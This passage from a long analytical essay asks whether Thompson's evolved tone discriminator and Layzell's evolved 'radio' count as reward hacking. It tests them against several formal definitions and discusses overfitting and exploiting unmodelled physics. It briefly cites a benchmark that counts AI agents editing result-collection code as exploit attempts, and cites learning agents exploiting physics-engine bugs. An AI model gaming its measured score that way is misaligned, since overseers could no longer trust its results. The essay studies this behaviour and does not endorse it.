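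(fmin / fmax) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

A steady 5 kHz oscillator has a ratio of 1 and scores 5,000. A received signal that varies between 20 and 25 kHz, averaging 22.5 kHz, has a ratio of 0.8 and scores 0.8 × 22,500 = 18,000. A steady 25 kHz oscillator scores the full 25,000.

| Circuit | Frequency score | Generates its own oscillation | Average distance from 25 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 5 kHz oscillator | 5,000 | Yes | 20 kHz |
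| Received signal, 20 to 25 kHz | 18,000 | No | 2.5 kHz |
| Steady 25 kHz oscillator | 25,000 | Yes | 0 |

The received signal would score higher than any steady oscillator below 18 kHz or above 32 kHz, unless their amplitudes differed greatly. The gap between 18,000 and 5,000 is equivalent to 1.56 volts of amplitude. The radios' outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, so a 5 kHz oscillator would need an output of roughly 1.6 volts to match the received signal's score.

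Early in a run, then, the search could select a receiver over a real 5 kHz oscillator that only needed to become faster. That choice would be a mistake if Layzell wanted a circuit that generates oscillation, but the right one if he only wanted a signal near 25 kHz.

### A definition that judges formulas

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* mentions the radio in its opening lines, as a circuit that listens to the oscillators of nearby computers "instead of building its own". Its formal definition compares two objectives, a proxy P and a true objective T. They are hackable, for a given environment and a given set of candidates, if the set contains some A and B such that

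P(A) < P(B) and T(A) > T(B)

In other words, the proxy prefers B although A is really better.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values all three equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and 2. The proxy and the true objective rank the two options in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

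The definition was written for policies, the rules by which a learning program chooses its actions. But it needs only two scores for each candidate, so it also works for circuits. With "generates oscillation" as the true objective, a circuit scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Layzell's formula gives the receiver 18,000 and the 5 kHz oscillator 5,000, while the true objective gives the receiver 0 and the oscillator 1. The formula ranks the receiver higher even though it does worse on the true objective, so the formula is hackable with respect to that objective.

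If the objective is "outputs a signal near 25 kHz", measured by average distance from the target, the formula and the objective rank the three circuits in the same order, so nothing is wrong with the receiver here. But the definition covers every circuit the board can produce, and the formula and the objective rank some other pairs in opposite orders. A steady 20 kHz signal scores 20,000, while one that wanders evenly between 18 and 32 kHz scores (18/32) × 25,000, or about 14,000, even though it is closer to the target on average (3.5 kHz away rather than 5 kHz).

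So the formula is hackable with respect to both objectives, but this alone can't tell us whether the radio is an exploit. The definition applies to a pair of objectives, so before we can classify a particular circuit we have to decide what the true objective was, which is the point in dispute. The 60 Hz floor is a reason to choose "generates oscillation", but that reason comes from the history of the experiment and can't be derived from the mathematics.

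Thompson's formula is hackable too, at least if a steady output matters for its own sake, because it scored the messy circuit of generation 1,400 above the cleaner one of generation 1,100. The search still ended with a clean discriminator, which fits the 2022 paper's warning that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Making a formula unhackable isn't always an improvement. A formula that gives every candidate the same score is unhackable with respect to any objective, because it never prefers one candidate to another. Layzell's first formula, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, came close to this among random circuits. Almost none of them oscillated, so the formula rarely preferred one to another and therefore rarely preferred the wrong one. Rewarding noise gave the search differences to select on, but also more ways to select the wrong circuits.

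For a finite set of policies, the paper proves that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs a further condition, which excludes some degenerate cases, but kept the definition. These theorems assume rewards that add up step by step, unlike Layzell's steadiness ratio. The idea is still easy to apply to a finite list of circuits, with a proxy that copies the true ranking but treats two neighbouring circuits as equal. That proxy is safe in theory, but it doesn't help an experimenter who must calculate the score from 20 voltage readings and can't measure the true ranking.

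*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a similar failure for models of the world. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. Neither Thompson nor Layzell evolved circuits in a model, so this definition does not directly fit their test set-ups.

### Definitions that judge a single result

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the 2022 definition is too restrictive and propose one that can apply to a single optimised policy. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true objective under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy.

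In one of their examples, self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. Its penalty for commuting time was about 25 times the base policy's.

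For evolved circuits, everything depends on the choice of base. Random circuits are an obvious candidate, since the search starts from them. But a random circuit almost never oscillates, so its true score for generating oscillation is zero, and the radio's is zero as well. The radio does no worse than the base and the definition doesn't count it as reward hacking. The proxy may not even qualify as reasonable. With P and T for the proxy and true scores, the correlation is the average of

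((P − mean of P) / σP) × ((T − mean of T) / σT)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If every circuit in the base has a true score of zero, σT is zero and the correlation is undefined.

Conventional oscillators are a better comparison than random circuits, because Layzell presumably had something like them in mind when he chose to reward steady signals near 25 kHz. Among working oscillators, high scores go with good oscillators. The radio is a much worse oscillator than any of these, so by this comparison it counts as reward hacking. Thompson's circuit doesn't count as reward hacking by either comparison. It easily beats random circuits, and on the two test tones it does about as well as a conventional design with a clock.

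A proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the question in another way, by applying the 2022 definition to only two policies, one optimised for a learned reward and one for reference. Whether Layzell's formula counts as hackable then depends on what the radio is compared with. With respect to generating oscillation, the formula is hackable if the other policy is a steady 5 kHz oscillator, but not if it is a steady 25 kHz oscillator, because the formula also scores that one above the radio.

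Other recent definitions are verbal and depend on the word "intended". Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". "Unintended" can mean that the designer did not foresee the method or did not want it. Thompson didn't foresee how his circuit would time a pulse, but he had decided beforehand to accept whatever method the silicon allowed. His circuit fits the definition only if unforeseen methods count as unintended, in which case almost every interesting result of an open-ended search would fit too.

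*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do long engineering tasks, defines reward hacking as pursuing the measured score "without doing the intended engineering work". The radio fits this definition well, since the intended work was to generate a 25 kHz signal. But the benchmark counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, for example by editing the program that collects the results. It records ambiguous specification gaming separately, and its auditors left out 11 borderline cases. Mutations have no purpose, so the radio could never count as a deliberate attempt. That is a good reason not to call the circuit dishonest, but Layzell still didn't get an oscillator from it.

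### What the tests could not see

A circuit can also be judged without knowing what the designer had in mind, by checking whether its score depended on something the evaluator failed to measure. If the circuit would have lost its score under a more thorough test, it was exploiting a gap in the evaluation.

The radio clearly fails this test, because Layzell's program sampled each output for only 2 milliseconds. Suppose the received signal in the table stays between 20 and 25 kHz for those 2 milliseconds, but wanders between 5 and 45 kHz over a full second, with an average of 25. Its score over the full second is (5/45) × 25,000, or about 2,800. The steady 5 kHz oscillator scores 5,000, so sampling for longer would reverse the ranking. Layzell found the problem in much the same way, by looking at the output on an oscilloscope.

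Rewarding noise was a separate matter, because Layzell deliberately had the formula measure amplitude. The evaluator did not measure how the frequency behaved outside the 2 milliseconds or where the signal came from.

Dharna and colleagues suggest that flawed rewards generally call for a change to the reward, and loosely constrained environments for a change to the surroundings. Either change might have prevented the radio. Layzell could have changed the reward by sampling for longer, or changed the surroundings by putting the board in a metal enclosure. Dharna and colleagues say the boundary between the two kinds of flaw is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task. On that view, the PCs in the laboratory were part of Layzell's specification, though he had not written them into it.

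Thompson's test had blind spots as well. A single one-microsecond drop to 0 V during a half-second burst would lower the reading by about 0.1 on a scale of 65,280, too little for his equipment to register, so he had to look for rare spikes by eye. The test put almost no pressure on the search to remove such spikes, yet he could see none in the final circuit. A blind spot makes it possible for a search to go wrong, but we still have to check whether it did.

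In another respect, Thompson's circuit did depend on something his fitness test left out. The circuit timed only the high half of each wave, and testing it with waves of a different shape would have revealed this. But Thompson had asked for a circuit that separated two square waves, and it did, so this limitation matters only to someone who wanted a general frequency meter.

The ten successful oscillators also depended on conditions that the score left out. Using different transistors of the same type could shift the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A steady oscillator that is 7.5 kHz off target scores 17,500, slightly less than the receiver's score in the table. If a circuit is an exploit whenever it depends on a condition that the score left out, then these ten are exploits too, and Layzell's experiment produced no oscillators.

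Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a general reason to expect such gaps. They treat the quality of a result as having several dimensions, only some of which the evaluator measures. If w is the true importance of a dimension, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour, the optimiser acts as if the dimension's importance were

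λr + (1 − λ)w, if the evaluator measures it

(1 − λ)w, if it does not

They assume that λ is between 0 and 1 and that the optimiser has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. They then prove that the optimiser puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the designer would want.

A genetic algorithm is close to the extreme case because it selects only by score, so λ is effectively 1 and unmeasured qualities have no weight. Steadiness over a full second could appear in Layzell's circuits by luck, or as a side effect of selection for steadiness over 2 milliseconds, but the algorithm never selected for it directly.

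Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation and can't be treated as a correctable bug. That conclusion is too strong for these experiments. Their theorem shows that the result will be worse than the best possible, but not that it will fail at the task. Thompson's circuit fell short on qualities he hadn't measured and still separated the tones. Since every real test leaves something out, the theorem applies to good and bad circuits alike, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

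### What the designers would accept

The other way to judge a circuit is by whether its designers would accept it as what they had asked for once they understood how it worked. Thompson and Layzell still treated the FPGA circuit as a successful tone discriminator after they worked out that it timed individual pulses. Thompson's approval was not automatic, since he had rejected the early circuits that copied their input.

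Bird and Layzell did not count the radio among their successful oscillators, but they welcomed it as a new kind of sensor. They did not mention sensors when explaining why they ran the oscillator experiments, so they accepted the radio for a different purpose from the one Layzell had when he wrote the formula.

A weakness of relying on the designers' approval is that researchers have good reasons to like a surprising result, and they can describe the experiment afterwards in a way that makes the surprise welcome. Approval is a useful test only if it is based on whether the result met the original request. The radio did not meet that request, even though Layzell greeted it with respect and humor.

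The two criteria disagree about several circuits. The criterion that looks for blind spots in the fitness test counts against the ten oscillators, because the test never varied the transistors they depended on, but Bird and Layzell accepted them. Thompson's early copying circuits scored points through a quirk of the integrator, which measured something that wasn't in the circuits' behaviour. Thompson rejected them at once, but a criterion that looks only for omissions would miss them.

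The two views differ most sharply over the radio as a sensor. A large part of the case for calling the circuit an exploit is that the evaluation didn't check where the signal came from. Bird and Layzell valued the radio for much the same reason, because it used a channel to the outside world that no experimenter had specified. If Layzell had listed the PCs' emissions in advance and tested for them, he would have closed the loophole, but the circuit would no longer have been an example of what their paper set out to explain.

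## Whether a circuit that works only where it evolved is a solution

Thompson's tone discriminator worked on the corner of the chip where it evolved. The doubt is whether it would work at other temperatures, elsewhere on the same chip, or on another chip of the same model. Thompson tested temperature and position in 1996 and found milder problems than most retellings suggest.

### Heating, cooling and moving the circuit

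During the evolutionary run, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. Thompson heated it to 43.0 °C by putting a 60-watt light bulb next to it, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each temperature he measured the average output over five seconds for a range of input frequencies.

The circuit still told the tones apart at both temperature extremes, but with faults. At 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 V for a small fraction of the time instead of staying at +5 V. At 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes pulsed to +5 V instead of staying at 0 V. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of the evolutionary run.

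These small faults came from a large drift in the circuit's frequency limits. At 31.2 °C the output was steadily high for everything above about 4.5 kHz. Twelve degrees of warming pushed that limit past 10.4 kHz, the exact frequency of the upper test tone. Eight degrees of cooling lowered the other limit, below which the output was steadily low, from about 1.6 kHz to less than 1.04 kHz. In a design that counted the ticks of a quartz clock, the limits would hardly have shifted. The discriminator's faults stayed small because its two tones were a factor of ten apart. If Thompson had chosen tones of 1.5 and 5 kHz, the finished circuit could have separated them cleanly at its usual temperature, but its output for the higher one would have become unsteady beside the light bulb.

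Thompson did not find the drift surprising. The circuit's only time reference is the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delay all change with temperature. He wrote that it worked at every temperature the population had been exposed to, and that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

To test how much the circuit relied on its particular patch of silicon, Thompson also loaded the whole final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The string that had been the best lost about 7 per cent of its score, so the gap between its average outputs for the two tones had shrunk from 5 V to roughly 4.65 V. An output at the wrong level for 7 per cent of the time during one of the tones would reduce the gap by that much.

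Another of the fifty strings scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new region without further evolution. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. At five seconds a test, that took about seven hours, or 2 per cent of the original run. Thompson then moved the new population back to the original corner, where the current best string again lost some of its score and another worked perfectly.

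The circuit therefore needed adapting to its region of the chip, but only slightly. The variation within one family of related strings was enough to compensate for nearly all of the difference between the two regions.

### What "not portable" means

Moving a circuit within a chip is an easier test than moving it to another chip, because two regions of one chip went through the same manufacturing steps together. Thompson and Layzell loaded the circuit onto a different chip of the same model and reported in 1999 that it performed worse, but they gave no figure.

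Later writers describe this more harshly. Taubes, who visited the laboratory, says of Thompson's circuits in general that they wouldn't work on another chip or after a temperature change of a few degrees. Thompson's measurements contradict this for the tone discriminator, though it may be true of some of his other circuits. Gordon and Bentley write that the design "was not portable" to a different FPGA or even to a different area of the same one. Damn Interesting says, more accurately, that the program did not work reliably on other chips.

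By an engineer's standard, Gordon and Bentley are right that the circuit is not portable. A portable design works unaltered on every chip of the model, across the full range of conditions the manufacturer guarantees, and a design that loses 7 per cent when moved a few millimetres does not qualify. But none of Thompson's results shows that the circuit failed completely everywhere else, which is what a reader from outside the field will probably take "not portable" to mean.

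### Five chips at the limits of an envelope

Thompson ended his 1996 paper with a plan for evolving circuits that would work in a wider range of conditions. He would take about ten chips from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps, and vary the supply voltage. Each candidate circuit would run on every chip and be scored on its performance across all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so a test would take no longer than before. He was not certain the plan would succeed, since no set of tests covers every combination of conditions. But he was encouraged that the circuit had worked perfectly at the temperatures it was exposed to while evolving, and that the population had adapted easily to new silicon.

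Thompson carried out a version of the plan with five chips. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), he built it around an operational envelope, the range of conditions in which a circuit must work. According to Gordon and Bentley, the envelope covered temperature, power supply, variations in fabrication, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and the circuit's position on the chip. Whitley and colleagues add that he called the apparatus the Evolvatron.

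Thompson started with the final population from the tone experiment, which had performed worse when operating conditions changed. He evolved it further on five FPGAs held at the limits of the intended operating range. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

This is only a partial success, but it affects how one might judge the original circuit. If the discriminator had depended on a flaw in one corner of one chip, its descendants should have had great difficulty on five others. More likely, whatever slow effect it used to time a pulse also exists in other XC6216s and differs somewhat from chip to chip. The result doesn't prove this, because the population could have evolved another way of keeping time.

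Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, then ran a similar experiment that added a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuits could use or ignore. They again scored every candidate under a range of conditions. The clock ticks 300 times during the high half of a 10 kHz wave and 3,000 times during the high half of a 1 kHz wave, so it makes the two easy to tell apart in principle.

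According to Gordon and Bentley, the evolved circuit did use the clock. It behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as on the chip, whereas the 1996 circuit had never worked in simulation. A digital simulator models only gates, delays and the values 0 and 1, so a circuit that behaves the same way in one cannot depend on other physical effects to work. An engineer would still not have designed it that way, because its simulated waveforms were full of transient signals.

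Thompson and Layzell did not make the clock compulsory or ban loose feedback, yet they got a circuit that stayed within the digital abstraction. One explanation is that the requirement to work in many conditions took the place of the usual design rules, because circuits no longer benefited from effects that vary from chip to chip. But the experiment differed from the 1996 one in supplying a clock as well as in adding that requirement. A steady clock is such a convenient way to measure time that evolved circuits might have used it even on a single chip at a single temperature.

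Other work that Gordon and Bentley review supports the idea that evolved circuits are as robust as their tests. Stoica and colleagues evolved logic gates from individual transistors for use on custom chips, which cannot be reconfigured after manufacture. They tested the candidates at different frequencies and with different loads, and simulated some of them across several manufacturing processes, voltages and temperatures. Some of the final gates failed part of the full set of tests, but all those that went through the full validation worked when made in silicon. The group had also restricted how the inputs could be wired, so the tests were not the only reason the gates worked.

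The same group found that circuits can easily lose robustness. They took circuits that worked perfectly under standard conditions and evolved them further at extreme temperatures. After 200 generations, the circuits could cope with the extremes, but many worked less well under standard conditions, which the tests no longer included.

### Repetitions on a modern chip

The clearest case of an evolved circuit that fails to travel comes from the newer experiments on the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator without a clock, modelled on one of Thompson's early tasks. A microcontroller counted how often the output rose through 2 volts in one second, and the score was

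1 / |f − n|

where f is the target frequency and n the number of pulses counted. They then loaded the best circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, with a stronger signal and a completely different frequency from the one it had evolved to produce.

Temperature also affected the circuit badly. When the group heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. The evolved behaviour came back when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed to nearly its usual temperature.

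The chips differed by less than 6 per cent when they ran the group's hand-made oscillator, a long chain of cells feeding one another. Small differences in delay along the chain added up to only a small difference in the result. But differences of the same order were enough to change the evolved circuit's frequency many times over or stop it altogether.

This result is not good evidence about Thompson's circuit, because the iCE40 oscillator was erratic even on the chip where it evolved. Its output sat at a high voltage and dipped at irregular intervals, and each recovery counted as a pulse. Under the formula, a circuit that is four pulses off target scores 0.25, and one that is a single pulse off scores 1. The best circuit reached the maximum score after about 75 generations, in a one-second test when its frequency happened to be close to the target. When the group sampled its output over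 time, the frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz, which would score 0.01. Whitley and colleagues suggest that one second may be too short a test to enforce steadiness, though they also suspect the steepness of the formula and the finer structures of modern chips.

Thompson's tone discriminator, by contrast, had a wide margin on its own chip, and its largest known drop in performance after a move was 7 per cent. "Works only where it evolved" describes the iCE40 oscillator fairly well but overstates how much Thompson's circuit depended on its original location.

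*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) also reports a successful repetition of the tone experiment. It mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto an iCE40 and evolved a new tone discriminator there. Thompson's procedure therefore worked on a chip so different that nobody could have expected his original 1,800 bits to work on it. The 2022 work also achieved more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. Loading a circuit had taken Whitley and colleagues about 3.5 seconds, so a gain of that kind makes it much quicker to test on several chips, or to evolve a separate circuit for each.

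The available tools are still designed for a single chip. *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source program for experiments on the iCE40, lets users score circuits by pulse count, by how much the output varies, or by both. Its documented settings include many options, such as mutation rate and selection method, but they provide for only one connected FPGA and don't include temperature. As supplied, the program therefore selects circuits for how well they work on that one board. Whitley (2024) has since written a dissertation on this kind of evolution, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry*.

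### Fragility as overfitting

In machine learning, a system that does well in its tests and worse elsewhere is said to have overfitted, meaning that it has adapted to peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold in general. Gordon and Bentley discuss Thompson's circuit in these terms. They treat an evolved circuit as a guess based on a limited number of examples, and they count the temperature, the chip and the power supply among the conditions that the examples sample.

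Experimenters cannot avoid the problem by testing everything. Gordon and Bentley point out that a modern circuit may have hundreds of inputs, and that trying every combination of them once, even at millions per second, would take longer than the age of the universe. An experimenter who drops the usual design rules therefore has to rely on a chosen set of tests.

Circuits can overfit without relying on unusual physical effects. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson evolved simulated circuits to multiply two small binary numbers, testing them on only part of the multiplication table. The circuits failed to generalise to the rest, even when each generation was tested on a new random selection of entries. It would be odd to call those circuits exploits, since they had learned the cases they were shown.

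The tone discriminator's record looks similar, except that it generalised better. It handled new frequencies and performed only slightly worse at new temperatures and on new silicon. Its performance did not suddenly collapse the way one would expect it to if the score had been an artefact of the test.

An overfitted circuit does the intended job under the test conditions but fails under others. The radio exploited the specification instead, and it failed to generate its own oscillation even on the board and in the room where it was scored. More varied tests can fix overfitting but may not fix an exploit. Thompson kept the same task, added chips and temperatures, and got more robust discriminators. If Layzell had run each candidate on ten boards in a laboratory full of working PCs, he might well have got a receiver that worked on all ten rather than an oscillator.

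The term "overfitting" is hard to apply to Thompson's circuit, however, because it implies that the examples were meant to represent something larger. A student who memorises last year's exam has overfitted because this year's will be different. But if the circuit only ever had to run on the chip in Thompson's laboratory, that chip did not need to represent any others, and a close fit to it was an advantage.

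### Circuits made for one chip

Bird and Layzell defend the close fit between evolved circuits and their environments by comparing the circuits to specialised organisms, which exploit stable environments. A cave fish can be well adapted even though it would die in a mountain stream. Generality has drawbacks, and a specialist can do without it if its surroundings don't change.

Taubes makes the same comparison when he writes that the tone circuit could survive only in the environment in which it was born. But he also reports that Thompson himself described the problem as "overexploiting" the physics of the chips. The comparison with nature has another weakness, because a circuit, unlike a fish, is meant for someone to use. Whether its specialisation is acceptable depends on whether someone can use a circuit that works only where it evolved.

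Industry can sometimes use circuits that are tuned individually. Gordon and Bentley describe mobile-phone filters whose frequencies were slightly off because of manufacturing variations. Engineers used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the amplifiers in each filter until it met its specification. This let them use smaller, lower-power components, and the filters were already in commercial products. Takahashi, Kasai and colleagues applied the idea to digital chips. They added adjustable delays to a circuit that generates test patterns for memory, so that evolution could compensate for clock signals reaching different parts of the chip at different times. In simulation, this raised the share of usable chips by almost 50 per cent.

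The settings evolved for one of those filters would presumably be wrong for the next one off the production line, but this is not a flaw. The same is true of an artificial hand that Gordon and Bentley mention, whose control circuit evolves to recognise the electrical signals in one user's arm. A circuit that worked for everyone would probably work less well for that user.

Engineers have also proposed specialising circuits by temperature. Tech Briefs describes a scheme that covers a very wide temperature range with a set of evolved circuits, each for a small part of the range. In one test, an AND gate evolved at 27 °C gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C, so the researchers evolved another gate for 180 °C. Each gate works only in its own temperature range, as the designers intended.

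Whitley and colleagues accept that most evolutionary design takes place in simulation because manufacturers need designs they can reproduce on any device. But every chip has imperfections, and they consider it wasteful to ignore them when evolution might put them to use.

These examples support a circuit fitted to one chip better than a circuit fitted to one temperature. A chip's peculiarities change only through slow ageing, so they are a stable environment in Bird and Layzell's sense, while the temperature of a room is not. An open window took the tone discriminator outside the conditions it had adapted to, and a product that had to stay between 26 and 36 °C would need its own heater.

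Fitting the circuit to each chip also takes time. Engineers gave the phone filters a common design that evolution only trimmed, whereas Thompson evolved the entire configuration. Still, his relocation test suggests that he would not have had to start again for each chip. Suppose a manufacturer wants ten thousand copies, and every new chip behaves as the new region did. Trying all fifty strings of the final population on a chip takes a little over four minutes, so one test bench could pick the best string for every chip in about a month. Evolving every copy for another 100 generations would take the same bench nearly eight years. Real chips from different batches would probably differ more than two regions of one chip do, so picking from the existing strings might often fail.

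On this view, Thompson produced a population that could be adapted to new silicon and a procedure for adapting it. That is closer to the way the phone filters were made than to a finished design that a factory can copy, and it is more useful than the single string of bits that most accounts focus on.

### Whether anyone had asked for robustness

The choice among the three readings depends on whether Thompson's task was to produce a design that worked on any XC6216 or only a circuit for the chip it evolved on. The circuit was a legitimate specialized solution to the narrower task. It would not have met the broader one, and whether to call that overfitting or an exploit is debatable.

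Thompson knowingly left other chips and temperature out of his description of the task, since the Sussex group had already discussed the likely loss of robustness in 1995. He also knew how to ask for robustness. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, he proposed making tolerance of hardware faults "part of the task specification".

Gordon and Bentley explain that Thompson evolved his wall-avoiding robot's controller with one bit of its memory at a time stuck at 0 or 1, choosing whichever fault appeared to do the most damage. At first the search concentrated so heavily on the worst fault that the controllers lost their tolerance of others, but eventually it found controllers that could tolerate any single fault. He set no such requirement for robustness in the tone experiment. He added one in 1998, when he built the operational envelope, the range of conditions in which the circuit must work,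 into the test.

An engineer might answer that some requirements are too obvious to state. Someone who orders a bridge does not need to specify that it must stand up in winter. Thompson also wrote about making his approach practical for engineering, so he plainly hoped it would be useful outside the laboratory.

That answer is a good objection to selling the 1996 circuit as a product. But Thompson presented the experiment as a first step, reported the faults at 23.5 and 43.0 °C himself, and named the missing requirement as the next thing to work on. A hidden requirement can make a circuit an exploit only if somebody was relying on it, and Thompson was not. When the discriminator is judged against the task he set, its fragility limits its usefulness but doesn't make it an exploit.

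Layzell's ten successful oscillators fell further short of their designers' stated purpose than Thompson's tone discriminator did of his, although hardly anyone has criticised them. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors to suit manufacturers, but a manufacturer cannot use a design whose frequency may shift by 30 per cent with another set of transistors, unless someone tunes every copy. The oscillators were not, however, exploits in the way the radio was.

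## Whether using unmodelled physics is like using a bug

Dharna and colleagues place the evolved radio right after a series of cases in which learning programs exploited flawed or incomplete software. In one, simulated players trained at hide-and-seek found errors in the physics engine, the code that calculates how objects move. Seekers stood on boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter, because the engine let players move themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at a particular angle, and the ramps went through the wall and out of the game.

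This grouping suggests that using physics the designers overlooked is much the same as using a bug. If so, Thompson's circuit counts as an exploit as well as the radio, since nobody has yet identified all the physics the circuit uses.

### Circuits that work only in a simulator

Circuit design has a similar case to box surfing. John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in SPICE, a standard simulator that calculates voltages and currents from equations for each component. Gordon and Bentley report that these circuits are impractical to build because they rely on extremely high currents. The simulator doesn't rule out such currents, so the search could use them.

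An article on a personal website, *evolutionary algorithms and analog electronic circuits*, describes an evolved NOT gate that looked as if it might work but drew up to 200 milliamps from its supply. Another 210 milliamps flowed into the base of one transistor, the terminal that normally takes only a small controlling current. A real transistor of that type would probably have broken. The score did not include power consumption, and SPICE will simulate 100 amps flowing through a component that could never carry it.

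Layzell had given a general explanation in 1998. Simulators like SPICE are built for conventional design, so they model transistors best in conventional arrangements. An evolved circuit may use a transistor in a way that the simulator's equations model poorly, and its score then depends on behaviour that no real transistor has.

Conversely, circuits evolved on real hardware can fail in simulation. Simulations failed to reproduce either the tone discriminator or Layzell's working oscillators. Mrazek and Vasicek mention that about half of the logic gates Trefzer evolved on a reconfigurable transistor array failed in an analogue simulation.

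In both cases, the search went beyond the range where a model describes real components well. But the two failures aren't equally serious, because people want a circuit they can build, and they use the simulation to predict how it will behave. A circuit that works in SPICE but burns out on the bench has failed at its real task, while one that fails in SPICE but works on the bench is still a working circuit, even though the prediction was wrong.

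Engineers sometimes need a circuit to behave the same way in simulation and on hardware. According to Gordon and Bentley, Stoica's group tried to achieve this by testing some circuits in each generation on hardware and others in simulation. The group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two settings, to find effects that the simulator leaves out. The same mismatch could therefore lower or raise a circuit's score, depending on the researchers' goal.

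The radio fits this contrast less well than the tone discriminator does. Bird and Layzell report simulations of the successful oscillators but none of the radio, and the radio did not work as an oscillator even on the board.

### Whether physics can be in error

A defender of both circuits can argue that they broke nothing, because a capacitance can't be wrong in the way a game's physics can. The makers of the hide-and-seek game could call the box surfing wrong, since people can't propel themselves while standing on a box in mid-air. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference when they describe their earlier cases as involving software "whose assumptions we made and could, at least in principle, patch".

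But this argument would also excuse every computer exploit, because they all run on real hardware that obeys the laws of physics. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. An attacker can use this to alter data the program has no permission to change. The cause is an electrical interaction between adjacent parts of a chip, much like those Thompson suspected in his grey cells, and engineers rightly treat it as a security flaw.

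The argument also relies on an ambiguity in the word "error". The computer running the hide-and-seek game executed its code exactly as written, so in that sense nothing was broken there either. The code was wrong only in comparison with what it was supposed to represent. Although physics can't be in error, a chip can be wrong in the same way if it fails to do what its maker promised, for instance if its adder gives the wrong sum.

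By that standard, the analogue behaviour of Thompson's chip was not a bug. As Gordon and Bentley explain, a manufacturer guarantees digital behaviour only if the user keeps to certain limits on timing and operating conditions. The tone discriminator had unclocked feedback loops, so the guarantee never covered it.

Some conventional products depend on physical differences that a digital design leaves out. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* gives the example of physical unclonable functions, which use small manufacturing differences between chips to give each one its own identifier. These devices are useless unless the same design produces a different answer on another chip. Using such variation therefore can't by itself be an exploit, even though the variation would be a nuisance in an oscillator.

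### The digital abstraction as an interface

A critic can accept that the chip was not faulty and still object to how the circuit used it. The digital abstraction specifies how designers may use the gates and what they can expect in return, so it is what programmers call an interface. Programmers often regard bypassing an interface to reach the machinery behind it as a violation, even if the resulting program works perfectly. Thompson's circuit bypassed the digital interface when it used its gates as analogue amplifiers.

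Krakovna and colleagues offer some support for this comparison. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the underlying problem in such cases "isn't the bug itself but a failure of abstraction". The designers had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics, perhaps without noticing. A designer can make the same kind of mistake about a real chip.

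Thompson did not make that mistake. He and his colleagues had dropped the digital rules on purpose, so he had little reason to object when the circuit broke them. The critic would have a strong case if Thompson had asked for a clocked circuit and the search had found a way for signals to bypass the clock.

Thompson's circuit also did not bypass any safeguard built into the chip. Joining two outputs and setting one high and the other low might send a damaging current between them, so Xilinx prevented this by making every internal connection one-way. It left the use of a clock to the designer. No design could break the rules that protected the chip, and Thompson dropped only conventions that made its behaviour predictable.

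Harding and colleagues similarly say that the logic gates in another oscillator, evolved by Huelsbergen and colleagues, behaved bizarrely because the fitness function did not require them to stay digital.

Breaking an interface does harm when someone else is relying on it. Rowhammer is dangerous because other programs on the computer depend on their memory staying unchanged. In Thompson's experiment, no other circuit on the chip needed protection. His circuit is more like a program that relies on undocumented behaviour in an operating system. The programmer has attacked nothing, but has given up the maker's assurance that the program will run on the next version. Thompson gave up a similar assurance, which is why the circuit's performance dropped when he moved it.

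The interface argument is even weaker against the radio. Layzell's board held individual transistors, which engineers routinely use as analogue amplifiers, so the circuit had no digital rules to break. The radio did use an open switch as an input, but the successful oscillators almost certainly relied on the switches' electrical properties too.

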